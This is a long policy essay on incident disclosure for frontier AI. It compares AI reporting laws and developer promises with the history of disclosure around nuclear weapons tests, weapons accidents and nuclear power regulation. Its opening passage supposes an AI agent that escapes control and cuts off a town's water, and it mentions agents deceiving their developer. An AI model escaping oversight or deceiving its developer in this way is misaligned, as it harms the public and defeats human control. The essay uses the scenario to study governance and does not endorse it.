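The outcome changes most if the patient is unharmed. An agent has still escaped control and cut off a town's water, but nobody has died or been injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. Neither American state would require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The European AI Office would still receive a report by 5 March.

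### Models at work inside the company

An agent used by a developer's staff can cause harm before the public knows the model exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes regular reports on models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as research, writing training data or testing other models. The reports would also cover models available to customers, because the same model may have much more freedom inside the company.

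They would start with four questions, which they think developers can answer with little risk:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

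The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. California and New York already require part of this, since large developers there must give the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with weak safety practices has a reason to withhold evidence of them. Pressure to publish could even discourage it from examining those practices closely. They suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which would make developers less wary of scrutiny. Developers would still have a reason to withhold evidence, because a regulator might also find their practices inadequate and demand expensive changes.

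The paper argues that developers have little incentive to mislead in their reports, because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, since the paper also notes that outsiders can hardly check the reports without access to the models. In a promising exception the paper describes, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single risk assessment. An evaluator that examines several companies' models can make the kind of comparison that might have saved the TWA flight.

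### What the public loses

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it can leave the people who bear the risk uninformed. If only an inspector reads the chemical plant's report, the neighbours don't know to keep their children indoors, move away or demand a new manager. They also can't judge the inspector. If the plant reports ten exceedances in a year and the inspector does nothing, the neighbours can't tell that year from a safe one. Governments can be left out too. Australia and Singapore have both complained of late notice from AI developers.

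A case from American nuclear power shows how hard it can be for the public to check a regulator. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports it had received from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission could withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. INPO feared that plant staff would be less candid if the reports were public. That fear may have been justified, but the ruling also prevented outsiders from comparing what the Commission learned from the reports with how it acted.

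Defenders of confidential reporting reply that the public can have delayed or anonymised summaries. Anonymity works well in aviation because one pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a detailed account of a serious incident would often identify the company, and the public would learn very little from a summary vague enough to prevent that.

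Delay probably suits AI better. A developer could publish a short notice within days and a full account under its own name after fixing the weakness. New York could move in this direction because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the new office to consider requiring publication of information after a critical safety incident. For the public to check the regulator as well, the yearly summaries would need to state how many reports arrived, how long each review took and what the office did in response, but neither state's law requires all of this.

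### Comparing reporting rates

Denmark provides some of the best evidence that people report more when they feel safe doing so. In 2001 a new law gave its air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for what they reported. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Reports of aircraft that had come too close together rose less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The number of these incidents presumably did not triple in a year, so controllers must have been reporting a larger share of them. But the law also made failure to report an offence, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from the protections.

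California's first yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027, won't show whether AI developers report a larger share of their incidents to an authority in confidence than they would to the public. A low number of reports could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the narrow trigger or that companies hid them. A useful comparison needs an independent count of incidents, perhaps from evaluators inside the companies or from later searches of stored records.

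Suppose evaluators at several companies found 50 incidents that the companies had a duty to report in confidence, and 50 equally serious ones that they had promised to announce publicly. If the companies reported 40 of the first 50 but announced only 20 of the second, that would strongly support the third view. If they disclosed 40 of each, confidentiality would not have increased reporting, and only the danger of helping attackers would justify making the public wait.

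The comparison should also include 50 incidents that companies can report in confidence, knowing that the authority will publish an account naming the company after 90 days. If companies reported 40 of these too, temporary confidentiality would produce as many reports as permanent confidentiality. If they reported only 20, regulators would have to choose between learning about more incidents themselves and letting the public learn about any.

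## Do nuclear weapons programmes announce what outsiders cannot see?

Later searches of records have produced something like an independent count of incidents in nuclear weapons programmes. For decades these programmes could lawfully keep almost anything secret, and officials often had good reason to think an accident would never become public. Governments have since declassified many of the files, so historians can compare what officials knew on a given day with what they told the public.

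Most of the programmes had never promised to disclose anything, so their early history mainly shows how an organisation behaves when it is free to stay silent. A promise would have to improve on that behaviour. Promises came later. The United States had a standing rule on announcing weapons accidents by 1967, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report accidents that a new treaty did not cover.

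### The cover story for the first atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, planned its first test, code-named Trinity, for July 1945 in the New Mexico desert. The planners knew that people would hear the explosion, so in May William Laurence, a New York Times reporter working for the project, wrote a set of false announcements to explain it. Wellerstein (2011), in *Trinity test press releases (May 1945)*, describes how these covered increasingly serious outcomes. Form A reported that an ammunition store had exploded without hurting anyone, Form C left space for the names of the dead, and Form D reported serious damage to nearby communities.

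The drafts were nearly the opposite of a promise to disclose, because the project had decided in advance what it would announce for each degree of harm, and every version hid the cause.

The planners also relaxed a safety limit without telling people living nearby. The official standard for radiation was 0.1 roentgen a day. A plan by James Nolan, a doctor at the Los Alamos laboratory, assumed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a private research institute that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, agreed six days before the test that the army would evacuate people only if their total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens.

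The bomb exploded at 5:30 on the morning of 16 July. Groves, the general in charge of the project, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that people had seen the light about 180 miles away. He waited until news stories began to reach the Associated Press in Albuquerque shortly before eleven, then had the local air base issue a bulletin much like Form A. The bulletin added a warning that gas shells in the ammunition store might make it desirable to move a few civilians from their homes. This would have explained an evacuation caused by fallout, the radioactive dust that drops from the cloud. Wartime censors helped keep other explanations out of the newspapers.

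The government revealed the bomb 21 days later, on 6 August, when *Stimson Press Release* (Stimson, 1945) described the project after the attack on Hiroshima. No newspaper had exposed the cover story. The government dropped it because the bomb was no longer worth keeping secret.

It was much slower to disclose the fallout. The planners had overlooked the Ratliffs, a couple who lived with their grandson near a heavily contaminated canyon. Louis Hempelmann, the medical director at Los Alamos, later calculated that the family had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable limit was 1.4. His staff visited several times, asked after the family's health and sampled their drinking water. According to the National Security Archive, they apparently never mentioned a possible risk.

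The Ratliffs' dose was about 34 times the ordinary limit but below the level for evacuation. They were like the chemical plant's neighbours when a reading exceeds the old limit but not the one that management has quietly raised. Hempelmann said years later that a few people had probably received too much radiation but nobody could prove it: "So we just assumed we got away with it."

Outsiders did find traces of the fallout. Ranchers' cattle had burned skin, and the army bought 75 of the worst affected. Kodak, the film manufacturer, found spots on its X-ray film and traced them to packaging that fallout had contaminated in Indiana, over a thousand miles away. A Kodak physicist published the explanation in 1949. The Ratliffs could not learn from either discovery what dose they had received.

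### Castle Bravo and the fishing boat

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners of the test, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) recounts that the public had been told only that tests would take place in the Pacific that year. The navy had closed 57,000 square miles of sea around the site to keep spies away, not to protect anyone's health.

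Officials knew before the Castle Bravo test that fallout might reach people. In 1953 Thomas Shipman, who ran the health division at Los Alamos, wrote that nobody could be sure it would miss inhabited islands. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), explains that the task force planned to evacuate islanders only if radiation readings after the explosion required it. The task force thought moving them earlier was unnecessary, and the American commander in the Pacific thought it was politically undesirable.

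Fallout arrived within hours. The task force evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen over the next few days. On the day of the test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, announced only that an explosion had taken place. On 11 March it added that 264 people had been unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity during a routine test and that all were well. Two days earlier, a Cincinnati newspaper had printed a soldier's letter about the evacuees.

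Even this announcement was incomplete. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665, almost three times as many as the Commission mentioned.

The Commission also left out the crew of the *Fukuryu Maru*, a Japanese tuna boat, because it didn't know about them. The boat had been 14 miles outside the closed area by one account and about 25 by another, and American aircraft had missed it. Its 23 crew members sailed home sick and reached port on 14 March. The task force learned of them from the press two days later. Researchers later estimated that the men had received 290 roentgens, while the limit for the Commission's own staff was 3.9. Even if the Commission had honestly kept a promise to disclose exceeded limits, it would not have announced anything about the boat before 16 March, unless the promise had included a duty to search for people the fallout might have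 hit.

After the story became public, officials still tried to limit what people learned. At a press conference on 31 March, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, blamed the fallout on a change in the wind. The National Security Archive attributes the heavy local fallout mainly to the explosion, which threw up a great deal of debris because it took place on a coral reef. In July an American cannery found three radioactive tuna imported from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo for the time being.

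The secrecy eventually damaged the government's credibility. Within a week of the test, doctors had begun a study of the exposed islanders. Forty years later, a Marshallese senator, Tony de Brum, claimed that the Americans had planned the study beforehand and had used his people as test subjects. Kunkle and Ristvet argue persuasively that this is wrong, because the planning documents from before the test contain no such study and someone attached it to an older document afterwards without dating the change. But because the government misled people about the wind, it will struggle to convince them that the study was added after the test.

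### The tests that nobody announced

After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States and the Soviet Union tested underground, where an explosion is much easier to hide. The U.S. Department of Energy's list, *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, states that it leaves out some underground tests designed to release no radioactive material, but not how many.

On 7 December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed that the United States had carried out 204 secret nuclear tests, about a fifth of its total of 1,051. The Independent's *Secret US nuclear tests* reports that she said the main reason for the secrecy was to keep Moscow from knowing about the tests.

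Outside researchers had already identified 111 of the 204 tests, largely from earthquake records. The probability of exposure can usually only be guessed, but for these tests it was 54 percent over a period of up to thirty years. At that probability, officials are better off announcing a test than staying silent only if the penalty for concealment is at least 0.84 times what they lose by announcing. The actual penalty was close to zero, since secrecy was legal and nobody had promised to disclose, so it is unsurprising that officials stayed silent even though about half of the tests would be discovered.

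The figure is an average, and the chance of detection must have varied a good deal from test to test, because a large explosion shakes the ground more than a small one. Officials also cared about when a test would be discovered. An official who approved a secret test in 1965 could reasonably expect to retire before a seismologist found it.

The leaks from the secret tests are more troubling than the tests themselves. *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1993) reports that 36 of the 204 secret tests accidentally released radioactive particles into the atmosphere, apparently without lasting damage. The government had justified its silence partly by describing the unannounced tests as contained, but it did not announce them even when they leaked.

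Rival governments could often detect a leak, but they had their own reasons to keep quiet. The 1963 treaty also barred either side from letting radioactive debris cross its borders. According to the National Security Archive (2013), underground tests on both sides sometimes sent debris across borders, and an arrangement between the two governments spared each public criticism. So an event can be much more likely to be detected than to become public.

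The remaining 93 tests are the clearest case in this history of a government revealing something that outsiders had not found. But it did so between three and thirty years late, when candour carried little risk because the Soviet Union no longer existed and O'Leary had not ordered the tests. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993) describes her as trying to win new public confidence for her department. New leaders can often benefit from disclosing their predecessors' secrets, whereas a promise to disclose is meant to influence the people who would take the blame.

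### Two accidents in the autumn of 1957

Plutonium factories provide an unusually close comparison, because two of them had serious accidents eleven days apart.

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plant in the Urals after its cooling system failed. A local newspaper explained the strange light in the sky as the northern lights. Over the next two years, the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of contaminated villages without telling the public about the accident, which is now usually named after the nearby town of Kyshtym.

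On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The fire released radioactive iodine, which cows took in from the grass and passed into their milk. Officials had no existing limit for iodine in milk and had to set one within days. The authorities confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside (Flynn, 2023, *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*), which they could hardly have done in secret.

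Britain therefore announced its accident almost at once, and the argument then moved to its causes. A committee under the physicist William Penney delivered its findings on 26 October. On 8 November the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1957), but he published a less technical version of the report.

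Macmillan had already told his Cabinet that publishing the original report would not be in the public interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, documents released in 1988 show that he ordered a rewrite after members of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the reactor, raised concerns about the findings. The full report stayed secret for thirty years.

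In 1988 a minister defended the government's record by telling Parliament that the newly released papers included nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). That may be true, but thirty years of research and journalism had added to what was public by then, so the statement tells us little about what a farmer near Windscale could have learned in 1957. It does suggest that what had been kept secret was less about radiation than about who had made mistakes, and the employer of those people had a say in what the public read.

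The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Kyshtym accident until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, a biologist in exile, had described it in a British magazine in 1976, but the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. American intelligence had received reports of an accident by about 1960 and had not published them.

Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, so the fact that anyone could see farmers pouring away milk can't fully explain the contrast between the two accidents. But the same British government that announced the fire within days spent three decades hiding the report on its causes, which hardly anyone outside government had seen.

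### Bombs that fell in public

American officials normally neither confirm nor deny that there are nuclear weapons at any particular place. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 5230.16* (2003), the policy denies useful information to enemies, makes deterrence more effective and helps protect the weapons from sabotage and terrorism. It works only if officials give the same answer everywhere, because if they denied the presence of weapons whenever they truthfully could, refusing to comment would effectively confirm that weapons were there.

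Giving the same answer about every base is a deliberate way to stop the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, in which outsiders infer bad news from silence. Outsiders then learn nothing about any of the bases from silence.

An accident makes the policy harder to maintain, because people living nearby may need to know whether to leave. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore has a written exception. Its *Nuclear accident and incident public affairs guidance*, which reissued an instruction dated 8 August 1967, provides for prompt release of information in the interest of public safety. The exception amounts to a standing promise to disclose, made before any particular accident happens.

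Three accidents show how American officials behaved before and after that date.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish coast and lost four hydrogen bombs. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. The air force at first acknowledged only the collision. It confirmed on 20 January that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, after a news agency reporter in the village broke the story. It did not admit until 2 March that one bomb was still missing, although a fleet of ships was by then searching for it within sight of the beach.

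On 21 January 1968, five months after the instruction, another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. This time the Pentagon said within about a day that the plane had been carrying nuclear weapons. The announcement was embarrassing because Greenland belonged to Denmark, which officially banned nuclear weapons from its territory and was holding an election that week.

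The faster announcement at Thule is the best evidence in these cases that a promise made in advance can change what officials say, but it is not very strong, because officials had other reasons to announce the accident quickly. They remembered how badly their silence at Palomares had gone, and they would have needed Danish help to deal with plutonium on Danish ice. They were also not candid about everything. Danes did not learn until 1995 that the United States had stored nuclear weapons at Thule for years and that a Danish prime minister had quietly allowed it.

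The third accident took place inside the United States. On 18 September 1980 a technician working on a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket, which punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing an airman and throwing its nuclear warhead out of the silo. The air force would not confirm to reporters or state officials that the missile carried a warhead, although Titan II missiles existed only to carry nuclear warheads, as the Soviet Union certainly knew.

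The air force could argue that the exception did not apply, because the warhead had stayed largely intact and released no radiation. The exception depended on whether public safety required an announcement, and the air force made that decision itself. But people near the silo had a fair reason to want confirmation of the warhead on the evening of the 18th, before the outcome was clear, because they would then have known how bad the next few hours might be.

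The department's later rules are more definite, at least on paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the “No Comment” Rule on Nuclear Weapons* (2015) quotes a version under which staff "are required to confirm" whether weapons are present after an accident in the United States, in the interest of public safety or to prevent widespread alarm. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 5230.16* (2023), the commander at the scene "may" confirm or deny their presence to prevent alarm. If the two passages cover the same situation, the department has made part of the earlier requirement optional.

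Overseas, American officials may confirm that nuclear weapons are present only if the host government agrees. This is a reasonable courtesy to an ally, but it gives a veto to a second government that may be just as embarrassed. At Thule, the Danish government would have had strong reason to use that veto.

The Defense Department has also published a list of its nuclear weapons accidents, with 32 entries from 1950 to 1980, ending with Damascus. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser cites a study by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, which found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in significant incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968.

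The Sandia study counted incidents that did not meet the department's definition of an accident, many of them probably minor, and one accident can involve several weapons. The study therefore does not show that the department hid more than a thousand accidents. But the department wrote the definition, and the public could not judge whether it was sensible without seeing the incidents it excluded.

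### A tolerated breach of a test limit

Governments make some of these promises to each other. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Castle Bravo had shown that designers can't predict exactly how powerful an explosion will be, so a test planned for just under the limit might exceed it.

The two sides therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, according to the text given by the Federation of American Scientists. Such breaches would be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations about them.

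The understanding does not require anyone to announce a breach. Suppose that foreign seismologists can be wrong about a test's yield by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A 160-kiloton test might then look to them like anything from about 107 to 240 kilotons, and a legal 140-kiloton test like anything from about 93 to 210, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The country that carried out the test has much better instruments on the spot and would probably know it had exceeded the limit, but it could wait to see whether the other side asked.

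This design suited two rivals that had to rely on imprecise measurements. If every doubtful reading had counted as a violation, they would have accused each other constantly. A duty to report slight breaches might have built some trust with little risk, since the agreement had already removed the penalty for them. Neither government appears to have reported such a breach voluntarily.

The tolerance was itself a relaxation of the limit. An American ambassador obtained it orally in October 1974. Fred Iklé, the director of the American arms control agency, complained in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a memorandum to the White House, that he had learned of it only two months earlier. The government later told the Soviet Union that it would put the understanding on the public record when it submitted the treaty to the Senate. The public therefore learned that the limit was not strict, presumably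 because senators would have objected to voting on it without being told of the unwritten exception.

### The accident treaty and the White Sea explosion

The other international promise is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the accident at the Chernobyl power station. It entered into force the next month and, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, has 136 parties.

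The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1991), in an official print by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident at a listed kind of facility releases radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. The list includes any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, but not nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the list, countries "may" notify others.

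The five nuclear powers tried to fill the gap with declarations. Egypt's statement on joining, held by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, records that China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had said they were ready to give notice voluntarily. Egypt evidently wanted to hold them to it. But the declarations set no deadline or penalty, and each government would decide for itself which accidents warranted notice.

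Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's obligations, had an accident of this kind on 8 August 2019. An explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five experts from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and two servicemen. The Defence Ministry confirmed an explosion the same day, according to The Barents Observer's *US brings up Russia’s crashed reactor-powered missile in UN disarmament talks* (2019). But the ministry said the accident involved a rocket engine, reported only two deaths and described radiation as normal.

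People nearby already had reason to doubt this. Sensors in the city of Severodvinsk, about 30 kilometres away, had registered a brief rise in radiation around midday, and the city's website reported it, then removed the notice. Russia's weather agency later said radiation had risen to up to 16 times the usual level, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl*. Rosatom acknowledged on 10 August that its staff had been involved, as DFRLab's *Possible Nuclear Catastrophe in Russia Under Tight Kremlin Control* (2019) notes.

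Two Russian monitoring stations stopped sending radiation readings on the same day to the organisation that watches for nuclear tests. The Atlantic Council's *With nuclear stakes, the world cannot afford Russian obfuscation* reports that more stations stopped over the next few days. The stations belong to an international network, but the Russian government operates them, so outsiders who rely on instruments to check a promise should ask who can switch them off.

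Good Morning America reported that a Russian deputy foreign minister maintained that the authorities had given "exhaustive explanations". The United States disagreed, and on 10 October an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a United Nations committee that the explosion resulted from a nuclear reaction that occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea bed. The Russian newspaper Izvestia disputed any link with that missile.

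Russia may not have broken the Convention. If the missile had a reactor, the accident was arguably on the Convention's list, but states must notify only if there is a risk to another country. DiNanno himself said, according to the Arms Control Association (2019), that the radioactive cloud "was not dangerous per se" and that his complaint was about the cover-up. However, Russia does not appear to have followed the voluntary part of the Convention by sending its neighbours a short notice. Such a notice would have revealed little that foreign intelligence services would not soon have worked out, and it would have spared people in Severodvinsk some anxious days.

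### How often the announcement came first

For each event, the useful comparison is between the first official statement of the damaging fact and the first sign of it that outsiders made public.

| Event | Damaging fact | When officials first stated it | Had outsiders already revealed it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trinity, 1945 | Fallout on nearby families | Years later | Only traces, in cattle and on film |
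| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Fallout on servicemen and islanders | After 10 days | Yes, in a soldier's letter |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Explosion of radioactive waste | After 32 years | Yes, in 1976 |
| Windscale, 1957 | Radioactive release | Within days | Apparently not |
| Palomares, 1966 | Hydrogen bombs on board | After 3 days | Yes, in the press |
| Thule, 1968 | Hydrogen bombs on board | After about a day | Apparently not |
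| Damascus, 1980 | Warhead thrown from the silo | Not during the emergency | Widely assumed |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Nuclear material involved | After 2 days | Yes, through local sensors |

In two of the eight cases, Windscale and Thule, officials were the first to tell the public the damaging fact, and they did so promptly. But they could expect it to come out anyway, because contamination in the milk around Windscale and on the ice at Thule would soon have revealed it. Neither case therefore passes the strict test of whether a promise works. The announcement of the 93 undetected underground tests comes closest, but by 1993 the people who made it had very little to lose.

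Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and they are not a fair sample. Historians write more about cover-ups than about accidents that officials announced the same day and that were later forgotten, so the table may make weapons programmes look worse than they were.

The opposite bias is probably larger, because a case can enter the table only if somebody exposed it or a government later released the papers. Russia, China and several other nuclear states have released far less than the United States, and the American files still have gaps. The secret underground tests are the only group here with both an official total and a count of those outsiders had found. A historian working in 1992 from public evidence alone would have missed 93 of the 204 tests and could not have known it.

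## Do legal deadlines make nuclear power operators report?

The weapons programmes could usually decide what to announce. American nuclear power operators, by contrast, must report most things that go wrong by a legal deadline, and federal inspectors work at their plants. Under these rules, operators generally report routine trouble quickly, and the public can read the reports. But operators in both the United States and Japan have been much less candid about facts that threatened to close a plant or ruin its owner.

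### The limits in a reactor's licence

The technical specifications attached to an American reactor's licence turn the assumptions of its safety analysis into operating rules. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if the analysis assumes a maximum cooling-system pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set that as the limit.

A plant that exceeds a safety limit must shut down until the NRC allows a restart. Operators deal far more often with limiting conditions for operation, which state the minimum equipment that must work. When a plant fails to meet one, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to shut down or follow the remedy in the specifications. The remedy usually has a time limit. For example, an operator might have 72 hours to repair one of two emergency generators before having to start shutting down.

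### From the telephone call to the written report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sorts events by urgency, and a separate rule requires written reports.

| Deadline | Examples of what the operator must report |
| --- | --- |
| One hour | The declaration of an emergency; an emergency departure from the technical specifications |
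| Four hours | The start of a shutdown that the specifications require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; a safety event about which the operator plans a news release |
| Eight hours | Serious damage to the plant's safety barriers; the loss of a function needed to cool the reactor; sending a contaminated person to hospital |
| 60 days, in writing | Most of these events, and most operation that the specifications prohibited |

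During an event, the operator must immediately report any worsening and any plant behaviour it does not understand. In a more serious emergency, it must also switch on a data link to the NRC within an hour, so the regulator does not depend entirely on what managers choose to say.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires the written report to be clear enough for an outside expert to follow. The report must cover causes, human errors, consequences, planned corrections and similar events at the same plant, and name an employee who can answer questions.

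Under one exemption, an operator need not report a past breach of the specifications if, by the time it discovered the breach, they had changed to allow the operation. This resembles what the chemical plant did when it raised its limit after exceeding it. The danger is limited because the operator can't change the specifications without the NRC's approval, and the exemption doesn't cover a breach that the operator already knew about.

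If a company building a reactor can't finish evaluating a possible serious defect within 60 days of discovering it, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to state in an interim report when the evaluation will end. OpenAI's track for large investigations has no such deadline.

The NRC publishes the telephone notices on its website, and most of the written reports are public too. Its *Event Notification Report for July 1, 2003* (2003) includes an emergency shutdown from the day before. Entries give the date of the event and the time of the notice, so readers can see how long reporting took. The *Event Notification Report for December 29, 2025* (2025) shows that Washington State reported an 18 December event at a Seattle cancer centre the following evening. Readers of OpenAI's incident reports can't check its six-day deadline in this way.

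Operators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still disagree about what counts as a reportable event. NRC guidance describes a plant where two cooling pumps stopped and the plant's staff shut the reactor down, following a written procedure. The operator reported the shutdown, then withdrew the report, arguing that the shutdown was planned because staff had followed a procedure. NRC staff disagreed because the failed pumps had forced the shutdown, and the operator accepted this. Nobody can overrule an AI developer that makes the same kind of argument about its own promise.

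The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also relaxed the reporting rules themselves. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance and gave operators 60 days instead of 30 to file a written report. The NRC made the change openly, and it probably did the public little harm.

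### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Since 1983, American law has allowed reactor operators to break the terms of their licences but required them to report doing so. This is probably the closest legal precedent for promising to disclose a relaxed safety limit.

Section 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations allows an operator to depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency if it needs to act immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. The operator must tell the NRC within an hour of the departure and explain it in writing within 60 days.

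A senior operator licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or someone higher in the company, must approve a departure from a licence condition or technical specification beforehand. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the higher-ranking person needs neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required both people to agree, but the NRC did not insist on it. An executive worried about the cost of damaged equipment could therefore overrule the senior operator, who knows the reactor best, but would have to justify the decision to the NRC afterwards.

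OpenAI's competitor clause also lets the company relax its requirements if it discloses the change. But OpenAI may do this because of what a rival has done, whereas a reactor operator may do it only to protect the public. The NRC can check the operator's stated reason against the plant's records. OpenAI's promise is stronger on timing, since the public should apparently hear before the change takes effect, while a reactor operator in an emergency often has to act before reporting.

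A second exception lets an operator depart from its licence in a national security emergency, when the national command authority, acting through the NRC, says that national security objectives immediately require it. The one-hour rule doesn't mention these departures. The NRC would still know about them because the instruction comes through it, but the public might not.

### Asking permission to run past a limit

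Most conflicts with the licence are less dramatic. Suppose the licence gives an operator 72 hours to repair a generator before the reactor must shut down, but the repair needs 120. Shutting down can carry risks, and the repair may be nearly finished. The NRC can then issue a notice of enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce a particular limiting condition for a short time.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) sets out the procedure. The operator explains the fault, its repair plan and why it could not reasonably have avoided the situation. It also proposes temporary protections, such as stopping other maintenance. The NRC's inspector at the plant checks the claims as far as time allows, and NRC analysts make their own estimate of the risk.

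Under an NRC guideline, which is not a strict limit, the extra time should add no more than 5 in 10 million to the probability of damage to the reactor's core. If a plant's yearly probability of core damage is 1 in 100,000 with both generators working and 7 in 100,000 with one broken, two extra days would add 6/100,000 × 2/365, or about 3.3 in 10 million. Three days would add about 4.9 in 10 million, just within the guideline, and four would add about 6.6 in 10 million.

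The operator must request discretion before it breaks the condition, because the NRC will not grant it for a violation that has already occurred. Discretion can never permit operation beyond a safety limit or cancel a duty to report, and the NRC can still punish the operator for whatever mistake led to the request. The NRC publishes its decision. An operator therefore gains something by coming forward in time, which is rare among disclosure arrangements in this field.

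The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* covers notices of enforcement discretion by plant for every year since 2000. It has 20 entries for 2003 and 24 for the eleven years from 2015 to 2025. It includes two denials, in 2012 and 2013. There may be so few because the NRC was generous, or because operators usually discuss a problem informally before making a request. The NRC need not document these conversations if no request follows, so an operator that expected a refusal could drop the idea without creating a public record.

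The public gets no say before the NRC agrees to a relaxation through a notice of enforcement discretion, and the plant's neighbours learn of it only afterwards. In its manual, the NRC instructs staff to change the licence instead whenever possible. People normally have 30 days to comment on such a change, though the NRC can shorten that period or, in an emergency, skip it.

### One week of deadlines

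In a hypothetical case, a reactor must have two emergency generators, and its operator has 72 hours to repair either one. The first generator fails on Monday. On Wednesday the engineers realise they need until Saturday, so the operator asks the NRC for 48 more hours.

On Friday a storm brings down the power lines and the reactor shuts down automatically. The second generator starts, but the operators need more cooling water than expected. No other source is available in time, so the senior operator takes water from a tank that the technical specifications require the plant to keep full.

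| Time | Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 6:00 | First generator fails | Repair it or start shutting down by 6:00 on Thursday |
| Wednesday evening | NRC grants 48 more hours by telephone | Written request from the operator by Friday; NRC's letter by Tuesday 11 May |
| Thursday, 6:00 | Plant runs past the 72 hours | Written report by 5 July |
| Friday, 14:00 | Storm shuts the reactor down | Telephone notice by 18:00 |
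| Friday, 14:10 | Operator declares an emergency | State or local authorities first, then the NRC by 15:10 |
| Friday, 14:30 | Senior operator uses the reserve water | Telephone notice by 15:30; written report by 6 July |

The first failure requires no telephone notice, because the second generator still works. The public could read about the storm in one of the next event reports and about the extra 48 hours once the NRC posted its letter. Nobody at the plant has a strong reason to hide these events, because the operator did not cause the storm, the NRC approved the longer repair, and the reactor would probably restart within days. A case in which an honest report could close the plant would be a harder test of the rules.

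### The first day at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. According to the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, the plant's managers declared an emergency shortly before 7 a.m. Their first call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, and the office did not learn of the accident until about 7:45 a.m.

In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required operators to report significant events immediately, mainly over a dedicated line to a duty officer available around the clock.

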